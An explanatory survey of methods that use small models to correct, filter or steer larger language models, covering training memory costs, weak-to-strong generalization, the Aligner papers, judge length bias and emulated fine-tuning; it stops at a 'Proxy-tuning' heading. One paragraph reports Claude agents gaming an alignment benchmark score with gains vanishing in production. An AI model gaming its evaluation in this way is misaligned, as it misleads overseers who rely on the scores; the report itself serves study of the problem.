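# Using small models to correct larger ones or filter their training data, instead of aligning the large model directly

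## How a small model can stand in for training a large one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any document, but this training does not make its answers reliably helpful, truthful or safe, so developers add a further stage called alignment. Normally they train the large model directly, changing its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes a great deal of memory and computing time, especially for larger models, and people who can reach the model only through a company's interface cannot do it at all. Researchers are therefore interested in giving some or all of the job to a small model.

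*What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) defines "small" only relative to another model. BERT, with 110 million parameters, is small compared with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small compared with GPT-4. Parameter counts are a rough guide to the capability gap, meaning how much better the large model is than the small one at a given task.

### Direct training and what it keeps in memory

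The simplest form of training is supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good answers to a set of questions, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The training itself involves only one model, but memory must hold its weights and, for each parameter, a gradient (the direction and size of its next change) and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) puts the total at about 18 bytes per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 126 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of computation.

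Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with a fine-tuned model and adds human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and influential case, in which OpenAI tuned GPT-3 with human preferences as the reward signal. The comparisons train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The large model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the large model's weights to favor higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists the four models this requires at a minimum: the model in training, a critic that also trains and estimates how well an answer will score, a frozen reward model, and a frozen copy of the starting point. Each frozen model needs only about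 2 bytes of memory per parameter. With all four the same size, Srivastava and Aggarwal calculate a total of 40 bytes per parameter, or 280 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model. Li, Li and colleagues observe in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) that recent reasoning systems mostly drop the critic and compare several answers to the same prompt instead. This lowers the total to about 140 gigabytes, plus the memory for whatever scores the answers.

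Direct preference optimization removes the reward model as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train straight on preference pairs, where a pair is two answers to one question with one marked as better. For each answer y to a question x, the method computes how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

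r(y) = β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting point, and β sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π_ref. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, and the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly change the weights most. The trainable model and the frozen copy together need about 20 bytes per parameter, again 140 gigabytes in the example. A large part of the method's appeal is that the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

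These figures grow in proportion to model size, so at 70 billion parameters they range from 1.3 to 2.8 terabytes. They assume that training updates every weight. A developer can use much less memory by freezing the original weights and training adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The experiments in *Efficient RLHF* used adapters throughout because PPO on the full weights took too many resources. The savings from using a small model therefore depend heavily on whether the large model would otherwise be trained in full or with adapters.

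### Where a small model can act

Suppose someone asks whether mixing bleach with ammonia will clean a bathroom faster, and a large model says yes because both are strong cleaners. In fact, the mixture gives off toxic gas. A developer who wants a small model to do most of the work of improving this answer can use it before the large model is tuned, while the large model is generating its answer, or after the answer is finished.

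A small model can choose the data before a larger model (the target model) is tuned. Suppose a developer has a large pool of example questions and answers. Some are careless, and one might recommend combining household chemicals. The small model, acting as a filter model, scores every example, and the developer trains the target model only on examples that score high. If the filter works, examples with sound safety advice stay in and the bad one is removed. Superfiltering is a method used at this stage. Filtering makes the training set smaller or better, but it does not replace direct training, since the target model's weights still change.

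A small model can steer a large one during generation. The developer tunes one copy of the small model to give careful answers and keeps an untuned copy. Suppose the untuned copy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of the reply and "No" 0.2, while the tuned copy gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Tuning has made "Yes" one fifth as likely and "No" three times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio of tuned to untuned probability is the log-ratio signal, the same quantity as in the brackets of the formula above, but computed with small models. The developer can multiply the large model's probabilities by the ratios. If the large model gave "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the products are 0.12 and 0.9, so the reply now most likely starts with "No". Alternatively, the developer can have the large model write several complete answers and keep the one with the highest signal. Both methods leave the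 large model, here the upstream model, unchanged.

A small model can rewrite an answer after the upstream model has written it. This corrector takes the question and the upstream model's reply and produces a revised reply, in this case a warning about the gas and advice to use one product at a time. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors of this kind in *Aligner*. The corrector needs only text from the upstream model, so the approach works even where the weights and probabilities are secret. However, it requires running a second model on every question.

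### What "weak" means

Papers on these methods often describe a weak model helping a strong one, but "weak" can mean several things that don't always occur together. The model may have fewer parameters. It may be less accurate at the task, as smaller models usually are, though Chen and Varoquaux point to small models that beat general large ones after fine-tuning on a narrow domain. Or it may have learned less about what people want from an answer, such as whether someone asking about bleach would prefer a flat refusal or an explanation.

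A small corrector may still have good knowledge of what people want. Ji and colleagues trained theirs on revised answers from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on such answers would do badly at most tasks on its own, but it learned what people want from models and people far more capable than itself. When it improves the output of a mid-sized chat model, it is partly passing on GPT-4's judgment. That can be very useful in practice, but it is poor evidence that a supervisor can improve a model that knows more than it does.

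### Weak-to-strong generalization

The framing began with that harder problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI were concerned with supervising models that might one day do work too complicated for people to check. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, so they ran an analogous experiment on the question "can small models supervise large models?" (OpenAI, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2023).

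A small model trains on correct answers to a task and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a large pretrained model (the strong student) trains on those labels. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels to show how well the student could perform at best. The hope was that a large pretrained model already represents the task well internally, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring out that ability. Otherwise, the student might learn the supervisor's mistakes too and end up only as good as the supervisor.

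Performance gap recovered measures how far the hope is borne out:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student trained on its labels scores 72, and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 available points, a value of 0.6. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

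Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size, but they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, and recovery shrank as the student grew. Results were worst on reward modeling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is the closest of these tasks to alignment, because the supervisor's weakness is in predicting what people want.

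Some changes to the training helped, but none worked on every task. An extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label, raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modeling. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy on the reward task often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data, as the student began to copy its supervisor's errors.

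Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons the real problem may be harder. Their student models had been trained on vast amounts of competent human writing, which included good answers but would not include superhuman ones. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, so it could imitate the supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate those of a tiny model.

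This measure can fall even when the student improves, which matters when reading later work. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on science questions. The GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.7, the student 77.9 and the ceiling 93.4, a recovery of 46%. With a better supervisor the student reached 88.1, but recovery was 45% because the supervisor itself scored 83.8, which left a smaller gap to close. Recovery can also be negative. On a reading comprehension task, the confidence term that had worked well for Burns and colleagues left the student 2.7 points below its GPT-2 supervisor, a recovery of −11%.

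The measure is still in use. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that two human researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap in a week, using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. A group of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. However, Anthropic's technical write-up describes agents gaming the score in unexpected ways, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

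Correction and filtering work differently from this setup, so they can fail in different ways. Burns's supervisor supplied labels without access to the student's answers. Training on those labels changed the student's weights, and the student gave the final answer and could outperform its supervisor. A corrector receives the large upstream model's answer and produces the final one, so anything that model got right survives only if the corrector copies it faithfully. A filter model only selects from answers that people or other models produced, and its mistakes are discarding good examples and keeping bad ones. So a high performance gap recovered does not show that correction or filtering works, nor does a good corrector show that weak labels are enough.

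### Judges and the net preference rate

Open-ended replies, such as advice about bleach, can't be scored against an answer key as classification tasks can, and paying people to compare thousands of them is slow, so researchers commonly use a language model as the judge. It receives the question, two answers and an instruction, and outputs which answer is better or that they are tied. Ji and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4 separate instructions for judging harmfulness and helpfulness. For helpfulness, they instructed it to disregard safety and to be careful about verbose, redundant answers.

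The reason for that warning is that language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, even when these are less clear or less accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) attributes this finding to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues. The bias is a particular worry with correctors because adding a caveat or an explanation lengthens a reply whether or not it improves it.

Newer judges seem less prone to length bias, though the evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversation prompts, and found a length bias below 0.011 for every one, roughly a tenth of the effects in studies from around 2023. The paper warns against generalizing, because it used a single instruction and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of them and found that Llama and two other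 judges favored the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned toward the shorter one (−0.12). I think the bias now depends on the judge and the test, and I would be most suspicious of it in results from 2023 and 2024.

Many of the experiments on correction summarize such verdicts as a net preference rate. Ji and colleagues define it as wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties:

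net preference rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties) × 100%

If a judge prefers the corrected answer on 45 of 100 questions, prefers the original on 25 and calls the other 30 ties, the rate is 45% − 25% = 20%. The rate ranges from −100% to 100% and is zero when wins equal losses. Papers often report a rate of 20% as a 20% improvement in helpfulness, which is misleading because the rate doesn't measure how much better any answer became. A corrector would also score 20% by narrowly winning 60 comparisons and losing 40, or by fixing 20 terrible answers and leaving the other 80 unchanged.

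The rate also depends on the upstream model. A corrector that repairs every bad answer and copies every good one can score close to 100% on a model that is nearly always wrong, but only about 5% on a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

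## Experiments with small models that rewrite a larger model's answers

Most of the evidence on small correctors comes from *Aligner*. Ji and colleagues, at Peking University, trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each one to rewrite the answers of 11 upstream models without further tuning. Small rewriters such as LMCor already existed in 2023, but Aligner was meant to be more general. A developer would train it once and could then attach it to any chat model, including one available only through a company's interface.

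### How Aligner learns to correct

Each training example is a triple: a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions from instruction datasets, conversations users had shared online, and prompts people had written to provoke harmful replies. Eight open models, from Alpaca-7B to Vicuna-33B, answered them. People and stronger models then revised the answers. Quality filtering left 50,000 triples.

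The training is supervised fine-tuning with a different prompt. The corrector receives the question and the original answer, with an instruction to make the pair more helpful and harmless. The loss is

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where μ_φ is the corrector, φ stands for its weights, and E is the average over all triples. The loss falls as the corrector gives more probability to each token of the corrected answer. The upstream model doesn't appear in the formula, so its size has no effect on the cost of training. In code, the difference from ordinary fine-tuning is one line.

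Revising an answer should be easier than writing one, since the original already supplies most of the content. But a corrector also has to learn when to leave an answer alone, so Ji and colleagues added a warm-up. They first trained the model on triples whose "correction" was simply the original answer, so that it learned to copy, and then on real corrections. They tried warm-ups on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and found that warming up improved the final corrector. The best amount is unclear, because the paper reports a peak at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, but the largest warm-up would have used only 25,000 of the 50,000 triples.

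The trained corrector changes bad answers a lot and good ones a little, rather than either copying an answer or rewriting it completely. To find out how, Ji and colleagues recorded a 7B corrector's internal activations on copied and on corrected text, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. Adding or subtracting this direction could make the corrector do anything from plain copying to much more revision than usual. The amount of editing varied almost linearly with the amount added or subtracted (R² of about 0.93), which is good evidence that the direction controls how much the corrector edits.

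They also concluded that the early layers determine how much to change and the later layers make the changes. The evidence for this is thinner, consisting of activation plots for two question-answer pairs. The corrector revised one answer and mostly copied the other, and the plots differ mainly in the early layers.

### Who wrote the corrections

GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The paper doesn't account for the other 23%. They may be original answers that already met the guidelines, since Ji and colleagues kept those unchanged. Both models had instructions to remove harmful content with as few edits as possible and without adding outside information. The annotators first wrote a harmless answer and then a correction that was also helpful.

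Half of the triples came from models far larger than any of the correctors, and more than a quarter came from people. Ji and colleagues present Aligner as a new form of weak-to-strong generalization, but for nearly every upstream model they tested, at least one of Aligner's supervisors was more capable than the model being corrected. The main exception is GPT-4, and its corrector had learned partly from GPT-4's own revisions of weaker models' answers. A proper test of weak supervision would need corrections from a model no better than the corrector, and the paper has no such experiment.

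### Results on 11 upstream models

GPT-4 judged each original answer against its corrected version. The table gives net preference rates for Aligner-7B, in percent. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each contributed 700 prompts on harmful subjects. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats false statements.

| Upstream model | Helpful, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | Harmless, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA | Reliable, TruthfulQA |
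|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 | 2.0 |
| Beaver-7B | 21.9 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26.4 | 12.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 37.6 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.0 | −1.0 | 55.9 | 33.6 | 3.2 |
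| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.9 | −5.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 20.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Average | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract gives Aligner-7B's average gain in helpfulness as 68.9%, while the body gives 21.9%, because the two figures come from different test sets. The 21.9% is the mean of the BeaverTails and HarmfulQA averages above. The 68.9% is the mean of 82.5% on Empathetic Dialogues, in which people describe emotional situations, and 55.2% on DialogSum, a set of dialogues to summarize. The average gain in harmlessness is 23.8% in both the abstract and the body.

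The empathy test suits a corrector well. In one example, a parent has caught their daughter watching YouTube against orders, and Alpaca-7B advises taking the tablet away. Aligner-7B's rewrite acknowledges the parent's anger and recommends an open conversation. A judge looking for empathy will nearly always prefer the second answer, and the net rate was above 90% for eight of the 11 models. Ji and colleagues also made a training set of 4,300 prompts from the same dialogues, so the corrector may have been trained on similar questions.

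Both averages are poor guides to everyday use, because BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are about harmful subjects. MT-Bench, which has 80 general instructions, better reflects ordinary questions. The average gain on it was 14.4%, but GPT-4 gained only 5%, a net gain of four questions. On AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that adjusts for the length of answers, Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. This small improvement is probably the paper's most convincing result for ordinary questions.

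Six of the 11 upstream models had also written original answers for the training set, so the corrector had already been trained on their mistakes. For the other five, the averages are about 21% for helpfulness and 17% for harmlessness. Excluding Claude 2 lowers the helpfulness average to about 10%.

Aligner-7B lowered helpfulness on HarmfulQA for Llama2-70B-Chat, Llama2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-33B. Ji and colleagues say the main benefit for safety-tuned models is that overcautious answers become more useful, but for Llama2-70B-Chat the 7B corrector raised helpfulness by 5.2% on one test set and lowered it by 6.6% on HarmfulQA. The 2B and 13B correctors raised it on HarmfulQA by 21.3% and 6.3%, so the size of the corrector doesn't explain the loss. Averaged over all 11 models, larger correctors did somewhat better on harmlessness, but helpfulness showed no clear trend with size.

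Harmlessness rose most for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. GPT-4's gain of about 27% is more surprising. Ji and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4's short refusals, which scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness and which a corrector could improve by adding an explanation. For example, when a user asked for brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 declined in one short sentence, while Aligner-13B declined but added remarks about consent and suggested joining a community group. It is debatable whether the longer refusal is any safer.

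The corrector did little for the strongest model on tasks with right answers. Aligner-7B reportedly improved GPT-4's results by 0.1% on the MATH benchmark and 0.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while Llama2-7B-Chat gained 12.8% on MATH.

### Self-critique and direct training as alternatives

A developer could also skip the corrector and ask the upstream model to criticize and revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues tested this on four models. For GPT-4, self-critique raised helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, while Aligner-7B raised them by 17.5% and 26.9%. Prompts from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which ask for a revision according to written principles, raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 20.0% and its harmlessness by 9.7%.

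For the three weaker models, Aligner-7B beat self-critique on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With Alpaca2-7B, it improved helpfulness by 36.6%, against 30.1% for self-critique, and harmlessness by 58.9%, against 14.4%. Self-critique made Beaver-7B's answers more harmful, with a net rate of −11.6%. For Llama2-13B-Chat, however, the Constitutional AI prompts improved harmlessness more than Aligner-7B did (27.4% against 19.5%).

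One plausible explanation is that a strong model is better than a small corrector at making its own answer more useful, while the corrector applies a particular safety standard that the strong model wouldn't apply unprompted. If so, self-critique should become more competitive with small correctors as upstream models improve.

Ji and colleagues also compared correction with direct training. They tuned Alpaca-7B on the same data in three ways and had the judge compare each tuned model with the original Alpaca-7B plus a corrector. On helpfulness, the corrected answers beat supervised fine-tuning by 23.1%, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by 24.4% and direct preference optimization (DPO) by 49.1%. On harmlessness, they beat RLHF by 21.9% and were practically level with the other two. When three public preference datasets replaced the corrections as training data, the corrector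 beat RLHF and DPO by 3% to 33%.

This is a good result for correction, but the upstream model had only 7 billion parameters, the same number as the middle-sized corrector. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small corrector can match direct training of a much larger model.

### Retraining the large model on corrected answers

A developer with access to the larger model's weights can also use the corrector to produce training data and then discard the corrector. For supervised fine-tuning, the corrected answer is the target. For RLHF and DPO, the corrected and original answers form a preference pair, with the corrected one preferred. Ji and colleagues tried this on models of three sizes. The table shows the average change in helpfulness and then in harmlessness, in percent, over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

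| Model in training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +14.0 / +63.7 | −38.9 / +62.6 | −51.3 / +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | +28.4 / +59.6 | +21.6 / +43.9 | −9.6 / +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | +8.2 / +61.6 | not reported | not reported |

Supervised fine-tuning helped at every size. Preference training made the models much safer but often less helpful. After DPO, Alpaca-7B lost far more helpfulness comparisons than it won. Ji and colleagues observed that these models had become conservative and gave little information. They suggest that learning a reward model first and then optimizing against it adds noise, but that can't explain the results for DPO, which has no separate reward model and did worse. It seems more likely that the better answer in each pair differed from the worse one most consistently in its caution. Preference training pushes a model toward whatever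 separates the two answers, so it could easily have exaggerated that caution.

The paper describes the method as a weak model correcting a strong model's answers so that the strong model can learn from them. However, according to a footnote, the original answers in the training data came from Alpaca-7B, so the 13B and 70B models learned from corrected versions of a 7B model's answers, not their own. The improvement at 70B shows that such data can help a large model, at least one with only basic instruction tuning, but not that a small corrector can find and fix a 70B model's mistakes well enough to train it.

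In a second experiment, which did use the model's own answers, Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2-7B for three rounds. In each round, a corrector trained on that round's human preference data revised the model's current answers, and the pairs of old and new answers became the preference data for further training. For comparison, they also ran three rounds of ordinary RLHF and DPO directly on the human preference data. This made the model more helpful but left it unsafe, whereas with the corrector the model became safer and its helpfulness also rose in every round.

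The paper's explanation is that ordinary preference data comes from other models or earlier versions, so it fits the current model less well as training goes on, while corrected answers stay close to what the model writes. This is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the results, because Alpaca-7B also trained on corrections of its own answers in the earlier experiment and had the largest loss in helpfulness. The two experiments used different correctors and data, and the paper doesn't establish which difference mattered.

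### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete. If a model makes a mistake early in a calculation, everything after it may be wrong too, and a small corrector would have to redo the whole solution. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) runs the corrector after every sentence instead, so a small model can fix one step and leave the rest of the reasoning to the larger model. After the upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector reads the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, and either copies the sentence or rewrites it. The corrector's version is added to the answer, and the upstream model continues from there. The loop ends when the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches a maximum length.

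The loss has the same form as Aligner's, except that the corrector predicts one corrected sentence from the question, the preceding text and the original sentence. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote the corrected sentences, so the supervision again came from strong models. In one training example, the task is to find the remainder when a base-12 number is divided by 8. The original sentence wrongly converts the number to 2989 and the corrected sentence gives the right value, 2485, though both leave a remainder of 5.

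On 700 questions from the three easiest levels of the MATH benchmark, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 questions. Lou and colleagues then trained Llama3-70B-Instruct itself as the corrector. The gain was 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction, less than one question more than with the 8B corrector, and reached 4.1 points within the next five rounds.

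The paper interprets this as a sign that the method draws mainly on the upstream model's own knowledge, so a small corrector is enough. But the 70B model gained just as much from a corrector with no advantage in size, so part of the benefit may come from checking each step a second time, or from the three annotator models' corrections. Having an untrained model check each sentence would have helped separate these explanations. The corrector's size did matter when the upstream model was the weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct. An 8B corrector added 11.3 points, and a 2B corrector added 6.1.

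The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are less reliable. The abstract reports that a 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%. Both figures are from round 7. In six of the seven preceding columns of the results table, the corrected answers were more harmful than the originals, with net harmlessness rates as low as −32.7%. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in round 3 and fell to 9.9% by round 10, as the answers became too long. Harmlessness fell from +9.7% in one round to −23.1% in the next, and Lou and colleagues attribute such swings to unstable evaluation. A developer would have to choose the number of rounds in advance, without these scores as a guide.

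The paper also reports that Stream Aligner beat the original Aligner, listing the original's scores as 21.3% and 7.2%. Those are exactly Aligner-2B's scores on HarmfulQA in the 2024 paper, but the prompts for Stream Aligner came from a different dataset. The comparison on mathematics is fairer because Lou and colleagues retrained Aligner for it. In that comparison, a 2B corrector working sentence by sentence did about as well as a 70B corrector working on whole answers.

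### Correctors with other goals, and correctors without training

Aligner is trained toward one fixed standard of a better answer. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the goals into the prompt, so a user can ask for, say, a more honest and more humorous answer. Each training example pairs two existing answers to one question and names the goals on which one is better. The corrector is trained first to copy answers, then on pairs that are equally good on the named goals, and finally on pairs in which one answer is better. The preferences came from reward models, GPT-4 and, for a mental health dataset, domain experts. Yang and colleagues report improvements on 10 upstream models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and on six goals that were absent from training. The better answer in a pair was usually not an edit of the worse one, so this training does less to teach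 the corrector to preserve the original text.

Correctors may not need special training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared Aligner-7B with two ordinary chat models of similar size that were only prompted to correct answers. Each corrected the output of three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A panel of three language models preferred the corrected answer to the original on 89% to 95% of questions for Aligner-7B, 95% to 99% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 90% to 94% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, depending on the test set. A panel of reward models also rated the three correctors roughly the same.

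Some caution is warranted with these figures because unaligned base models are easy to improve on and the judges agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.28 for the language models and 0.43 for the reward models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also newer and better than Llama2-7B, the model Aligner-7B was built on, though a developer can have that advantage without training anything.

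In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing trained and untrained versions of the same models. They built six correctors, each for one type of harm, as adapters on IBM's Granite models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, along with a router that chooses which one to use. The router worked well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 80%. But the ordinary Granite chat models, with only a prompt, rewrote harmful answers about as well as the trained correctors. The design also uses the same model to write and correct the answer, instead of a small external model, so a developer needs access to its weights.

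Some systems give the rewriter information that the original model lacked. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims, retrieves evidence for each, and estimates the probability that each claim is true. An ordinary instruction-following model then revises the answer using the doubtful claims and the evidence, and the system keeps the revision only if the measured share of supported claims goes up. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report better factual precision than earlier methods achieved. However, the tool that guides the corrections is built on the one that scores the final answers, which gives their method an advantage. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) instead corrects a model before it produces any text, using a module of 34 million parameters to adjust the next-token scores of a frozen Gemma model.

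### What a GPT-4 judge can establish

Before-and-after comparisons can show fairly well whether readers would prefer the corrected answer. Ji and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with human judges in a double-blind test of Aligner-2B. For GPT-4's corrected answers, the human judges found a 14.0% gain in helpfulness, against 12.5% from the GPT-4 judge, and a 25.4% gain in harmlessness, against 29.2%. Figures for the other three models were similarly close. The human and automatic judges may still have disagreed on individual questions, but the improvements are evidently not just an artifact of the automatic judge.

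The size of the improvements is less certain. GPT-4, which judged the answers, also wrote 43% of the training corrections, so the corrector had learned to write the kind of answer its judge would write. The judge also had instructions to avoid ties wherever possible, so a corrector that copies a good answer and adds one polite sentence can get a full win.

Length may also have affected the results. After correction, Claude 2's answers were 3.4 times as long and GPT-4's were 1.6 times as long. Claude 2 also had by far the largest gains in helpfulness. The Llama2 chat models' answers became about a quarter shorter, and two of the three models lost helpfulness on HarmfulQA. But Alpaca-7B improved a great deal while its answers stayed the same length, so length can't explain all of the results.

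A net preference rate also hides unnecessary changes, because gains on bad answers can outweigh damage to good ones. Azmat and colleagues measured how much of the original text Aligner-7B kept when it processed answers from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution. About half of the answers it changed substantially were already harmless. Their figures imply that it heavily rewrote 16% to 22% of all harmless answers. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since Aligner is also meant to make answers more helpful, but frequently rewriting acceptable answers is a risk for any developer whose upstream model is already good.

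A comparison with the uncorrected model can't show whether direct training would have worked better. Azmat and colleagues come closer to answering this with StrongREJECT, a test that scores replies to 313 forbidden requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible). The Llama base model scored 0.055 with Aligner-7B, compared with 0.020 for the instruction-tuned Llama. The corresponding scores were 0.079 and 0.025 for Granite, and 0.026 and 0.665 for Mistral. The corrector was therefore slightly worse than direct training for Llama and Granite but much better for Mistral, whose instruction-tuned version was more harmful than its base model.

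## Experiments that steer a larger model with a tuned small one

A corrector has to reproduce the good parts of the large model's answer, and a small model may spoil some of them. Steering mostly avoids this problem because the large model still writes most of the text. The small model shifts the large model's next-token probabilities, selects among its continuations or writes the opening. Most of these methods rely on the log-ratio signal, which compares a tuned small model with its untuned version.

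### Why the log-ratio can serve as a reward

Suppose r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to question x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over π's answers, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for differing from the untuned model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that difference as the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over π's answers.

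To find the best π, multiply π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divide by the sum of these products over all possible answers, Z(x). The result is a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and solving for the reward gives

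r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so the log-ratio alone determines how the answers rank. DPO uses the same algebra.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that the reverse also holds, so any tuned model is the optimum for the reward defined by the log-ratio between it and its base model, even if its developer used only supervised fine-tuning. That reward reflects everything the tuning changed, presumably including any unwanted behavior it introduced.

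### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used this result to combine models of different sizes:

π(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x) × π_small,tuned(y|x) / π_small,untuned(y|x)

The method assumes that tuning would have multiplied the large model's probabilities by about the same factors as it did the small model's, which is a bigger assumption when the capability gap is wider. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so the method applies the formula to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at each step. This only approximates the formula for whole answers.

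In the paper's illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives high probability to places but gets the city wrong. The large untuned model has the right facts but might continue with a year instead of a place. The combination gives the right city.

The experiments used three families of models, with 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the answers. Combining a small model's tuning with a large untuned model achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that the large tuned model had over the small tuned one. Helpfulness improved less. Applying a large model's tuning to a small untuned model mostly improved helpfulness. These results are a little discouraging for using a small model to supply the alignment, because the method recovered more of what the large model had already learned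 than of what large-scale tuning adds.

GPT-4's fact-checking was imperfect too. It agreed with crowdworkers only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but when Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

Generating each token requires one run of the large model and one of each small model. The small tuned model can instead draft several tokens, which the other two models then check in one pass. On the Reddit questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The large tuned model alone ran at 9.3 tokens per second, but drafting could speed that up as well.

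### Proxy-tuning

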